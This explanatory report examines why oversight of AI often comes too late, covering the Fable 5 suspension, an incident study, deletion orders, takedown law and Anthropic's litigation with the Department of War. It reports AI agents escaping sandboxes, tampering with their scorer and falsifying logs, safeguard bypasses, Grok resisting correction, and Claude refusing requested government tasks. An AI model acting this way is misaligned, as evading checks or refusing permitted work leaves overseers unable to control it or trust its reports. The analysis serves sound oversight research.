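# AI oversight that acts too late: slow review, late remedies and automatic suspension

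## What makes a remedy arrive too late?

AI oversight means checking how people and organisations use artificial intelligence, and stopping or correcting harmful uses. Courts, government agencies and the companies that build AI systems all do some of this work. They can use most of their powers only after deployment, when a system has been put into use. For example, a losing bidder contests a government contract, a citizen appeals against an automated decision, a regulator opens an investigation, or a developer invokes its own promise to pause. A remedy is what a court, agency or company can then order or do to stop or repair the harm, such as a halt, a recall, a deletion or a payment.

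A correct remedy can still come too late to matter. Suppose a court rules after a year that an agency should never have used a system, but the system has already decided every case in the backlog. The ruling then changes little beyond settling who was right. Some fields of law respond with automatic suspension, in which a filing, a date or a measured value triggers a halt without anyone first ruling on the merits. The halt comes sooner, but it also stops some activities that should have continued. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile for AI depends largely on two lengths of time.

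### Time to remedy and time to irreversibility

The time to remedy runs from the start of a deployment until a remedy takes effect. It has four stages: someone detects the problem, someone complains to a body with power over it, that body decides, and the deployer complies. The time to irreversibility also runs from the start of the deployment, but ends when stopping the deployment would no longer prevent or undo most of the harm. A remedy arrives too late unless the time to remedy is shorter than the time to irreversibility. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) includes the same comparison in its definition of control, which requires that people can step in "while intervention can still alter the outcome".

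In June 2026 all four stages took little more than three days. Anthropic, an American AI developer, released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. On Thursday night Amazon called administration officials with a report on bypassing the model's safeguards, and at least five other companies also called, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Friday the government pressed Anthropic by telephone to withdraw the model, without success. At 5:21 p.m. the company received an order barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its more restricted sister model, Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone, and Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m. Detection and complaint had taken about two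 days, the decision less than one, and compliance under five hours.

The halt was fast, but that did not show it was right. Anthropic replied that the reported weaknesses were minor and that other public models could also find them. It restored Fable worldwide on 1 July after training a filter against the bypass, as Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of halting machines in operation that also codes some 1,400 incidents of AI harm.

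Detection can take far longer. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with software tools) got past network restrictions in internal tests at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers had seen unauthorised traffic in May but, Rosenbacke and colleagues note, understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. Recognition took about two months from the first signs, even though the laboratory had full access to its own records. A faster court would not have helped during that time, because nobody yet knew what to complain about.

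Some deployers also cannot comply immediately. Perez explains that the running process in a chemical plant keeps heat, pressure and toxic material under control, and an abrupt halt can release them, so operators have to shut the plant down in a set order. When an AI agent is stopped, it leaves behind tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent, and someone must close each of those too.

### Collingridge's dilemma of control

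The problem is older than AI, and its best-known account is in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. Early in the life of a technology, people can still change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). Collingridge's example was the car, which designers could have altered easily in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a later legal analysis, argues that the dilemma arises because harms become evident only as people deploy a technology, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life, and those same steps make it hard to change.

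Collingridge advised choosing technologies that are insensitive to error, meaning that people can discover and remedy a wrong decision quickly and that the mistake costs little compared with the right choice. He called the cost of applying a remedy the "control cost". When nobody could know this cost beforehand, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them wastes less.

Some later critics, whom Genus and Stirling review, find the division into an early and a late phase too simple, because people keep shaping a technology in between. The objection partly holds for AI, since a company that runs a model on its own servers can watch real use for months and still change the model. It loses that power the day it publishes the model for download.

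### Five ways a deployment becomes hard to reverse

A remedy can arrive too late because copies of the model have spread, the harm to a person is complete, institutions have come to depend on the system, competitors have responded, or the developer has used the model to build its successor. Several of these can happen in one deployment, at different speeds.

**Copies.** How fast copies spread depends on how the model is released. A hosted model runs on servers that its provider controls, so the provider can monitor or limit use, revoke a customer's access, update the safeguards or retire the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, or "weights", and run the model elsewhere. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy.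 Hosting platforms can still take the files down, which deters casual users. Motivated users can find copies that others have saved or reposted, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and the developer cannot make anyone install a fix.

Anyone who has a copy of a model can also alter it. In one experiment that Toh and Jain cite, researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Tests that the original model passed are therefore poor evidence of how altered copies will behave.

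Open release also lengthens the time to remedy. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), developers cannot observe how people use the weights or trace a misuse to its source, which slows both detection and complaints. But the time to irreversibility can shrink to the time before the first downloads. This is why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) emphasizes what developers do before release.

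Open release can still be justified, because it lets outsiders audit a model, adapt it to neglected languages and run it without sending private data to a company. Losing the power to recall a model matters little if it is too weak to do serious harm. But open-weight models are no longer weak, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put them less than a year behind the leading closed models. Hosting a model offers protection only while its weights stay secret. Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025, but the same report warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

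Some harm is done before anyone can act, however the AI is hosted. Perez imagines an agent that sells a person's investments faster than the owner can read the confirmations. Switching it off a minute later leaves the trades in place, and reversing them is slow, expensive and incomplete. A patient who misses treatment because of a wrong risk score is even worse off. A later payment may compensate for the harm, but it doesn't prevent it.

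**Dependence** builds more slowly. Once a hospital or ministry has retrained its staff, rewritten its procedures and let the old system lapse, halting the new one interrupts the service. Collingridge called this entrenchment. He also found that long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure make mistakes slower and more expensive to correct. Some dependence never appears in any record, and an organisation cannot promptly switch off a system it does not know it is running. In a 2026 survey for a vendor of control tools, 82 per cent of organisations had discovered AI agents working without anyone's approval, and only a fifth had a procedure for shutting old agents down. Rosenbacke and colleagues advise treating the survey as rough.

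**Competition.** A halt normally binds one company, whose rivals may have built the same thing by the time the halt comes. In the Fable case, Anthropic maintained that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the capability that worried the government. If so, that capability remained available after Fable was withdrawn. Competition also makes companies less willing to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that a laboratory can slow only its own work, so one that pauses alone may fall years behind its rivals without making anyone safer.

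**Successors.** Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. If engineers use the model to write code or produce training data for the next one, halting it later does not remove its contributions to the new model. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that a company builds up "review debt" when it trains or deploys a new generation before adequately assessing the problems of the last. They want laboratories to publish how long each generation took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They do not offer the comparison as a measure of safety, because the length of a review does not show how good it was. When a model is used internally before release, a regulator that counts from the release date will overestimate the time it has left.

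### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A company launches a hosted model that causes harm at a steady rate for 120 days. A halt on day *t* prevents (120 − *t*)/120 of the total harm. In the fast case below, the halt takes effect on day 10, and in the slow case, on day 100.

| | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 4 days | 40 days |
| Complaint | 2 days | 10 days |
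| Decision | 3 days | 45 days |
| Compliance | 1 day | 5 days |
| Halt takes effect | day 10 | day 100 |
| Harm prevented, no copies | 92% | 17% |
| Harm prevented, if copies cause half of all harm after day 5 | 46% | 8% |

Without copies, the time to irreversibility is 60 days, because after day 60 more than half of the harm has happened. The fast halt comes well before day 60 and the slow one comes after it.

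Suppose that someone steals and copies the model on day 5. Neither halt stops the copies. If the copies cause half of the harm from then on, even a halt on day 6 prevents less than half of the total, so the time to irreversibility drops from 60 days to 5. The fast procedure is now too slow as well. Real harm seldom occurs at a steady rate. If most of it came in the first week, the fast halt would be too late even without copying, whereas harm that grew with the number of users would leave more time.

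### Four defaults while nobody has ruled

Every system of review needs a rule for the period before anyone has decided who is right.

Under the most permissive default, the system keeps running until final judgment. The deployer never suffers a wrongful stop, meaning a suspension that later proves unjustified, but any harm from waiting falls entirely on the people the system affects.

A stop on application lets a challenger ask for a halt before the case is over. A court can grant a preliminary injunction, an order that requires or forbids conduct until it decides the case, after weighing the harm from halting against the harm from waiting. A regulator can impose an interim measure, a temporary order issued before its investigation ends. Both shorten the decision stage, but the challenger needs persuasive evidence early, and a court or regulator must still rule. The length of the delay depends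 on who has the power to order the halt. Perez notes that under American workplace-safety law, an inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to petition a federal court. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own order for up to sixty days where a lawsuit is impracticable.

An automatic stop on filing takes effect without a ruling. An appeal has suspensive effect when the challenged decision has no force while the appeal is pending. A related rule, the standstill, forbids a planned step such as signing a contract or closing a merger for a fixed period, whether or not anyone has complained. In the invented slow case, a stop on filing would remove the 45 days of decision, so the halt would come on day 55 and prevent 54 per cent of the harm instead of 17. In the fast case, it would save three days and raise the figure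 only from 92 to 94 per cent. Neither halt would reach copies made on day 5, but a standstill before launch would at least delay the launch and everything that followed from it. These rules also hold up harmless deployments, including any that a rival challenges merely to cause delay. They may therefore include an override, a power to continue despite the suspension, usually on stated grounds.

An automatic stop at a measured threshold also removes the need for a complaint. In a process plant, sensors trip the shutdown valves when a reading crosses a set value, and in a common design a loss of power or signal has the same effect. Stock exchanges halt trading at price levels set in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that their own proposals still involve discretion, which people exercise earlier, when they define the trigger, and again when they measure and verify it. AI systems can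 tamper with the measurement. In the OpenAI incident, agents altered the program that scored them and falsified their own activity logs, so a threshold for such systems needs readings from a source that the agents cannot reach.

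## How often is harmful AI stopped, and what can be undone afterwards?

The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 was an exception. In most of the harmful AI deployments on public record, nobody halted the system. Perez found this using the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of reported harms and near harms that a nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, maintains. In May 2026 it held 1,480 incidents, the earliest from 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop rules for classifying incidents. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then applied the rules to the other 1,400, each without access to the other's answers.

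For each incident, the models were asked whether an AI system was central to the harm, what, if anything, had stopped the system, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez fixed these questions in advance and registered a procedure for settling disagreements before applying it to the full set. The AI was incidental to the harm in 187 incidents, which left 1,213 for analysis.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of those incidents, or 80 per cent. Of the other 241, companies withdrew or suspended their own systems in 76, agencies ordered a stop in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and a platform or cloud provider cut the system off in 34. The remaining 32 stops came from a technical cut-off inside the system itself, which is what people usually mean by a kill switch. The court orders included one in 2022 against facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. Of the 41 orders, 28 rested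 on public law, such as constitutional or administrative law, and 13 on private claims, such as tort or contract.

Perez counts a halt only if it interrupts a harm, which excludes apologies, investigations, later patches and withdrawals after the harm is complete. This rule is hard to apply consistently. In 2016 a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child, and the mall docked its robots within days. Perez does not record this as a stop, but does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian.

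The count is also a poor guide to how quickly harmful AI is stopped. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day after it began producing racist output. An Australian court set aside a debt from the automated "robodebt" scheme only after the government had stopped raising debts by that method, but the case still counts as a judicial stop.

### Missing authority and missing technology

Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have halted the system but did not. In another 506, no one had the legal or institutional authority to order or carry out a stop. In the remaining 126, someone would first have had to build the technology to stop the system.

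COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, is Perez's example of missing authority. American courts used its scores for years in bail and sentencing. Critics documented its inaccuracy and racial skew, but Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed its use at sentencing in 2016, subject to cautionary limits, and no institution existed to review or suspend it. A faster procedure does not help when nobody has the power to order a halt, and the time to remedy is then unlimited.

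Technology, rather than authority, was the missing element in most gaps that involved physical harm. Authority was missing in only 20 per cent of them, compared with 92 per cent of the gaps that involved economic harm, 90 per cent for societal harm and 83 per cent for informational harm. The balance between missing authority and missing technology also reverses as systems become more autonomous. Perez calls a system agentic if it pursues an objective over several steps and acts on the world with limited supervision, which includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots as well as software agents. Assistive systems support a human decision, and non-agentic systems only return an output. The counts of stops and unused stops below are calculated from the rates and totals that Perez reports.

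| | Non-agentic | Assistive | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 883 | 210 | 120 |
| Stopped | 155 (18%) | 48 (23%) | 38 (32%) |
| Stop available but unused | 190 | 103 | 47 |
| Authority missing | 467 | 34 | 5 |
| Technology missing | 71 | 25 | 30 |

Agentic systems had the highest rate of stops. In 47 of the 82 agentic incidents where the system was not stopped, a means of stopping it was available but nobody used it. That number may be too high, because Perez's rules put many doubtful cases in this category. In the other 35, something needed to stop the system was missing, and in 30 of those it was technology. A duty to build in a means of stopping would therefore leave many of the 82 incidents unchanged unless someone also had a reason, or an obligation, to use it.

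The 30 technical gaps among agentic systems are weak evidence about the software agents that now worry AI developers, because only six involved software agents. Fifteen involved vehicles and eight involved robots. A typical case is the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, in which the car's cameras failed to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. The car lacked a way to detect the hazard in time. Two of the 1,213 incidents involved resistance to being stopped. A Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and in 2025 the Grok chatbot kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. The physical harm category is also mixed, since 18 of its 51 technical gaps involved chatbots, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice.

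### How firm the figures are

The database contains only reported incidents, half of them from 2024 or later. Stops that prevent harm are seldom reported, so 80 per cent is not the failure rate of AI oversight in general. But the figure is fairly robust as a description of the recorded incidents. It rises to about 86 per cent if the contested cases are coded the other way, and is 82.6 per cent among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically.

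The judgments about what could have happened are much less reliable. Before Perez settled the disagreements, the two models gave the same answer on what stopped the system in 80 per cent of incidents, but on feasibility in only 60 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.32 for feasibility. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the labels on five. No agreement figure exists for the division between missing authority and missing technology. The breakdown by autonomy was not among the registered hypotheses, and it depends on the least reliable labels in the study.

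The rule for coding harm from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms, such as deepfakes, matters more than all of this. Perez treated such harm as a gap in legal authority because victims chiefly lacked a removal duty and a remedy that works across borders. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is the lack of reliable screening would call many of the same cases technical. Perez tested part of this choice by reversing the 78 disagreements that the rule had settled. This lowered the legal share from 80 per cent to 77 or 68 per cent, depending on which category those cases are moved to.

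But the models had already applied the rule while coding. A text search found it in both models' explanations for 249 of the 506 legal gaps, and in at least one model's explanation for 404. Excluding the 249 leaves 257 legal gaps and 126 technical ones, so 67 per cent are legal. Excluding all 404 leaves 102 legal gaps and 126 technical ones. Text searches are crude, and deepfakes are real harms that belong in the total. Still, the finding that authority is usually what's missing rests largely on deepfakes and similar content, and it should not be applied to hospitals or government agencies without separate evidence.

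### Orders to delete a model

When nobody stops an AI system in time, the remaining remedies try to repair what it has done or remove what it has left behind. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, has ordered companies to destroy AI models. Everalbum, which ran the photo app Ever, had trained a face-recognition model on its users' pictures without proper consent. If the FTC had made it delete only the pictures, the company would have kept the valuable model. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), the settlement therefore covered the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts, the numerical descriptions of faces taken without express consent, and any facial-recognition models or algorithms built with users' images. The final order in May 2021 gave Everalbum ninety days to delete the face data and models.

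In February 2024, a court ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete the images collected for its facial-recognition system, and any models derived from them, within 45 days. The order also banned the company from using such systems in its shops and online for five years.

Neither order gave outsiders a good way to check the deletion. Both rely on the company's own statement, sworn under penalty of perjury. The threat of prosecution deters a company with something to lose, but it does not help an inspector find a hidden copy. Anyone with access can copy a model's weights quickly, and Perez points out that further training can make a copy hard to recognise. The ban on use is probably easier to enforce, since employees and customers may notice cameras that are still identifying people.

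Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. According to *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a legal critique, the FTC first used it in 2019, initially against models made from unlawfully collected data. Regulators and litigants have since invoked it against models whose use, rather than creation, causes harm, and the critique concludes that it is often inappropriate. Everalbum built its model from misused photos, so destroying the model took away what the company had gained. If a sound model has made harmful decisions because someone deployed it badly, deleting it prevents more of them but leaves the earlier ones in force.

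The FTC now seems less inclined to order deletion. Deletion terms were common in its privacy settlements under Lina Khan, its previous chair, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. But its March 2026 settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group required no data deletion. In that case, OkCupid had given about three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, in 2014 without the users' knowledge.

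Clarifai deleted the photos anyway, along with the models it had trained on them, and certified this to the FTC on 7 April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. The deletion came about twelve years after the transfer and could not undo anything the models had already done. The public evidence for it is again the company's own statement.

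Regulators sometimes reverse a stop. In December 2024 the company Rytr accepted an FTC order that banned it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials. The FTC had alleged that the only likely use of Rytr's AI tool was to produce fake ones. Two commissioners dissented, and one of them, Andrew Ferguson, later became chair. The commission set the order aside in December 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. If the later decision was right, the order wrongly stopped the service for about a year.

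### Forty-eight hours to remove an image

American law now imposes the removal duty that Perez's coding rule treated as missing, but only for one kind of deepfake. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 lets a person in an intimate image shared without consent, real or AI-generated, ask a platform to remove it without going to court. The platform has 48 hours from a valid request to remove the image and must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. No judge has to rule first, so the decision stage almost disappears, but the victim still has to find the image. If she finds it three weeks after it was posted and complains the same day, a platform that takes the full 48 hours complies with the law, and the time to remedy is 23 days. An altered version, or a copy on another platform, needs a further request.

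Platforms had a year to prepare before the FTC (2026) began enforcing the duty on 19 May 2026 and opened a website for complaints. The week before, it had written to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X. Within days of the start of enforcement, the FTC (2026) warned 12 "nudify" sites, whose tools turn ordinary photographs into sexual images, that they appeared to lack the required complaints process. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $53,088. The news outlet The Record noted that these steps came six months after Grok began posting millions of nudified images, some of them of children.

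Reed Smith's *Covered platforms are you ready to take it down* predicts that a single complaint will be enough to prove a violation of the Take It Down Act if it shows a valid request and an image that is still online. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) asked victims to send in such complaints, but by late October the agency had apparently announced no lawsuit or fine under the Act. The Act's 48-hour limit applies only to platforms, so a victim whose request is ignored must wait for the FTC to act.

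Prosecutors have also used the Act against whole sites. In June 2026 the government seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of deepfake images and videos of famous women, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. A seizure closes the address where people found the images, but it does not erase copies that visitors had already saved or disable the software that made them.

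### Withdrawing weights that others have copied

A developer that withdraws an open-weight model cannot delete the copies that others have downloaded. An order to delete the model binds only the party it names. A legal power of recall, such as the EU's power over general-purpose models, is also directed at the provider.

Courts have dealt with copies before by acting on the services people use to find them. In the *Google Spain* case of 2014, the EU's Court of Justice required search engines, under certain conditions, to remove links from results for a person's name even if the original page stayed online. Delisting a model from a hosting platform works similarly. It remains uncertain how far such orders can reach across borders. Perez contrasts Canada's Supreme Court, which upheld a worldwide delisting order in 2017, with the Court of Justice, which declined to require worldwide removal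 of links in 2019.

Courts could also forbid the use of a model, as in the Rite Aid order, instead of trying to destroy every copy. Such a ban could work against a retailer or a hospital, which operates openly and has assets to lose, but it would do little against an anonymous user or one in a country that ignores the order.

Withdrawing an AI model late can still be worthwhile. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court kept an injunction protecting a claimant's privacy, even though the story had already appeared abroad and online, because further publication could cause more distress. The same reasoning applies to an open-weight model whose harm grows with the number of people using it, such as one that makes sexual images of classmates. Withdrawing it deters some users, which means fewer victims. The reasoning doesn't apply to a model that could help a single skilled group carry out a devastating cyberattack,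 because that group needs only one copy.

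## When will a court halt an AI deployment before trial?

Deletion orders and takedown duties usually come after the harm. A court can act sooner by granting a preliminary injunction, but the judge must then decide on partial evidence. Courts in the United States and Germany have ruled on several requests for such injunctions involving AI since 2025. Of the six rulings compared below, the fastest took about 11 days and the slowest 524, and two gave the claimant the order it wanted.

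### What the claimant must show

The current American test for halting an activity before trial comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2008. Environmental groups wanted to limit the Navy's use of sonar in training off California because they believed it injured whales. The Court held that a claimant must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without a court order, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order serves the public interest. Lower courts had required only a possibility of irreparable harm. The Court lifted the disputed limits because the Navy's need to train outweighed any harm to the whales.

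Harm is irreparable if a later judgment cannot make up for it. A shop can usually recover the money from a month's lost sales, so that loss is not irreparable, however large. The same loss can be irreparable when the defendant is the federal government, because the law often gives the victim no way to claim damages.

Courts apply a similar test when asked to suspend an official decision while they review it (a stay pending review). Under *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the court considers whether the applicant has made a strong showing that it will win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would injure others, and where the public interest lies. The last two factors merge when the government is the opponent. Companies that challenge a regulator's stop order in an American court often have to meet this test.

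*Nken* also shows how easily a court can misjudge what is reparable. The Court held that deportation is not automatically irreparable, partly because the government had assured it that people who later won their cases got help to return. In 2012 the government admitted to the Court that this assurance had been inaccurate.

A claimant who obtains a preliminary injunction normally has to post a bond, which compensates the defendant if the order proves wrongful. The judge sets the amount. A large bond protects a company from a mistaken halt, but a tenants' group or a small charity may be unable to afford it.

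### Comparing the two possible mistakes

The four-factor test has no rule for how a judge should weigh weak evidence on one factor against strong evidence on another. In 1978 the legal scholar John Leubsdorf proposed that courts should minimise the irreparable loss of rights that their own early mistakes would cause. Judge Richard Posner turned this into a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), a dispute between a manufacturer and its distributor.

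Let P be the probability that the claimant is right. If the court refuses the halt, it makes a mistake with probability P, and the claimant suffers irreparable harm H₁. If the court grants the halt, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − P, and the defendant suffers irreparable harm H₂. The expected cost of refusing is therefore P × H₁, and the expected cost of granting is (1 − P) × H₂. The court should grant the halt if

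P × H₁ > (1 − P) × H₂.

Suppose the claimant has a 40 per cent chance of winning at trial and stands to lose 100 if the court refuses the halt, while the defendant stands to lose 30 if the court grants it. The court should grant the halt, even though the claimant will probably lose at trial. But if the judge decides that money could later compensate for 80 of the claimant's 100, only the remaining 20 counts, and the court should refuse the halt.

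| Claimant's irreparable harm | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of granting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 × 100 = 40 | 0.6 × 30 = 18 | Grant |
| 20 | 0.4 × 20 = 8 | 0.6 × 30 = 18 | Refuse |

The tipping point is 45. Between the two rows, the judge has only reclassified the harm, while the AI system and the strength of the case are the same. The classification matters for AI because many of its harms, such as a refused loan or a lost job, look financial at first, yet few victims ever recover the money.

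A court that applied *Winter* strictly would refuse to halt the deployment in both rows, since a claimant with a 40 per cent chance is not likely to win. American appeals courts disagree about how strictly to read *Winter*. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, still allows an injunction when the claimant raises only serious questions about the law, if the hardships tip sharply in the claimant's favour.

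Posner offered the formula as an aid to the traditional test, not a replacement, and a dissenting judge in the case objected to substituting algebra for judgment. No court can measure P to one decimal place, but the formula shows what a faster trial can achieve. If both sides' harm builds up at a steady rate, halving the wait halves both, so the decision stays the same and a mistake does half as much harm. A faster trial helps far less when the harm happens all at once, as when a developer publishes a model's weights, unless the trial ends before that day.

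### When waiting is worth something

Economists reached a related conclusion by studying development projects that destroy natural sites. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher in one paper, and Claude Henry in another, showed that comparing average outcomes undervalues waiting when one choice is irreversible and better information is coming, because whoever waits can still choose either option later.

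In a hypothetical example, a developer thinks an open-weight model has a 60 per cent chance of doing good worth 50 and a 40 per cent chance of doing harm worth 60. Releasing it today has an expected value of 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 60 = 6, so releasing it seems worthwhile. But if three months of testing would reveal whether the model is good or harmful, the developer could release it only if it is good, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 50 = 30. Waiting is better unless the delay reduces the expected value by more than 24.

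The advantage of waiting nearly disappears with a hosted model. Suppose the developer could launch the model now, learn from three months of use whether it is bad, and withdraw a bad model after only 10 of harm. Launching has an expected value of 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 10 = 26, so waiting is better only if the loss from delay is less than 4.

The argument therefore doesn't always support a halt. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, for instance if patients miss a better diagnosis while a court considers the software. Waiting also has no benefit if nobody learns anything in the meantime. A trial will usually clarify the law but may reveal little about how a system behaves, and some faults appear only in use.

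### Anthropic v. Department of War

In the best-documented recent case, the American government had already halted deployment by excluding an AI company's products, and the company challenged the exclusion. A court order in the company's favor would therefore put the products back into use.

The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In late 2025 it asked to use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed except for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, for which it considered Claude unsafe. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop both exceptions, according to the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. He threatened either to designate Anthropic a supply-chain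 risk or to declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. Anthropic received two formal letters on 4 March, each based on a different statute. One is a 2011 law on the risk that an adversary will sabotage military systems. The other is a 2018 law on supply-chain security, and challenges under it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. As the law firm Jones Walker explains, this is why the dispute ran on two tracks.

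Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. Neither filing suspended anything, so the company had to ask each court for interim relief. By contrast, some protests by losing bidders stop a contract automatically unless the agency overrides the stop.

In California, Anthropic first sought a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within days. Judge Rita Lin instead took about two weeks to hear both sides on a preliminary injunction. The extra time produced useful evidence. On 17 March the government handed over the memorandum behind the designation, and the department's under secretary for research, Emil Michael, swore that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it could not reach a model running on the department's closed systems. Michael did not dispute this in a second declaration a week later. At the hearing on 24 March, the government's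 lawyer knew of no evidence that Anthropic could change its products without the department's consent.

Lin granted the injunction on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic filed suit. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond, and misused the 2011 statute. By then three contractors had ended their contracts with the company and three deals worth more than $180 million had collapsed. Because the order did not require the government to buy anything, she set the bond at $100.

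She also delayed the order for a week so that the government could ask an appeals court to block it. The order took effect on 2 April, 34 days after the first announcements. The next day the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, restored Anthropic's products to its systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026). The government appealed but did not seek an emergency stay.

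On 8 April, 30 days after the petition, three judges in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The D.C. Circuit (2026) accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm and described its legal challenges as substantial, but found that the balance favoured the government and offered a faster hearing instead. Anthropic now could not enter new defence contracts but could keep working for other agencies, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

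On 27 August, 171 days after filing, Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) decided most of the California case for Anthropic without a trial. By then the government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and it relied instead on a fear that Anthropic might tamper with a future update. Lin made the relief permanent, and this time she refused to delay it.

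On 25 September, 200 days after filing, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation two to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found ample support for the department's view of the risk. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The majority also held that the department had acted because of a contract term, not Anthropic's political views, and that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object.

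On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favored the executive.

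Even the accelerated review was slow compared with the exclusion. On 5 March the department had given its units 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. A win for Anthropic in Washington on 25 September would have come more than three weeks after that deadline.

### Why two courts weighed the same harm differently

The two courts had much of the same evidence about Anthropic's losses, and both accepted that some of the harm was irreparable. They differed on what kind of harm it was, how much an order would burden the government, and whether to estimate Anthropic's chance of winning.

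Under Ninth Circuit precedent, losing a constitutional right is irreparable harm in itself. The California court therefore counted the retaliation against Anthropic's speech as a continuing injury and did not require proof that the company had stopped speaking. The D.C. Circuit looked for such proof and found none, so it treated the harm as mainly financial. It also doubted that the losses were large, because Anthropic's chief executive had said publicly that the designation would not affect the vast majority of customers, and the dispute seemed to have brought in new ones. For both reasons, H₁ in the formula was much smaller for the D.C. Circuit than for the California court.

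The two courts differed even more on H₂, the harm to the government. Lin's order left the department free to drop Claude, so she saw almost no harm. The D.C. Circuit thought a stay would force the military to keep dealing with a supplier it did not want during a war. Anthropic's lawyer argued in May that the department could stop doing business with the company, according to Axios. That answers the D.C. Circuit's objection for direct purchases but not fully for contractors, who might have kept using Claude in defence work unless the department changed their contracts.

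Lin also estimated P and found it high, but in April the D.C. Circuit declined to consider the merits. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, under which a strong enough case can outweigh a larger harm to the other side. For example, if the government's harm were four times Anthropic's, the court should grant a stay whenever Anthropic's chance of winning exceeded 80 per cent. A court can skip this estimate only if it thinks the harms are so unequal that no realistic chance of success would change the result, or if it treats the balance of harms as a separate requirement.

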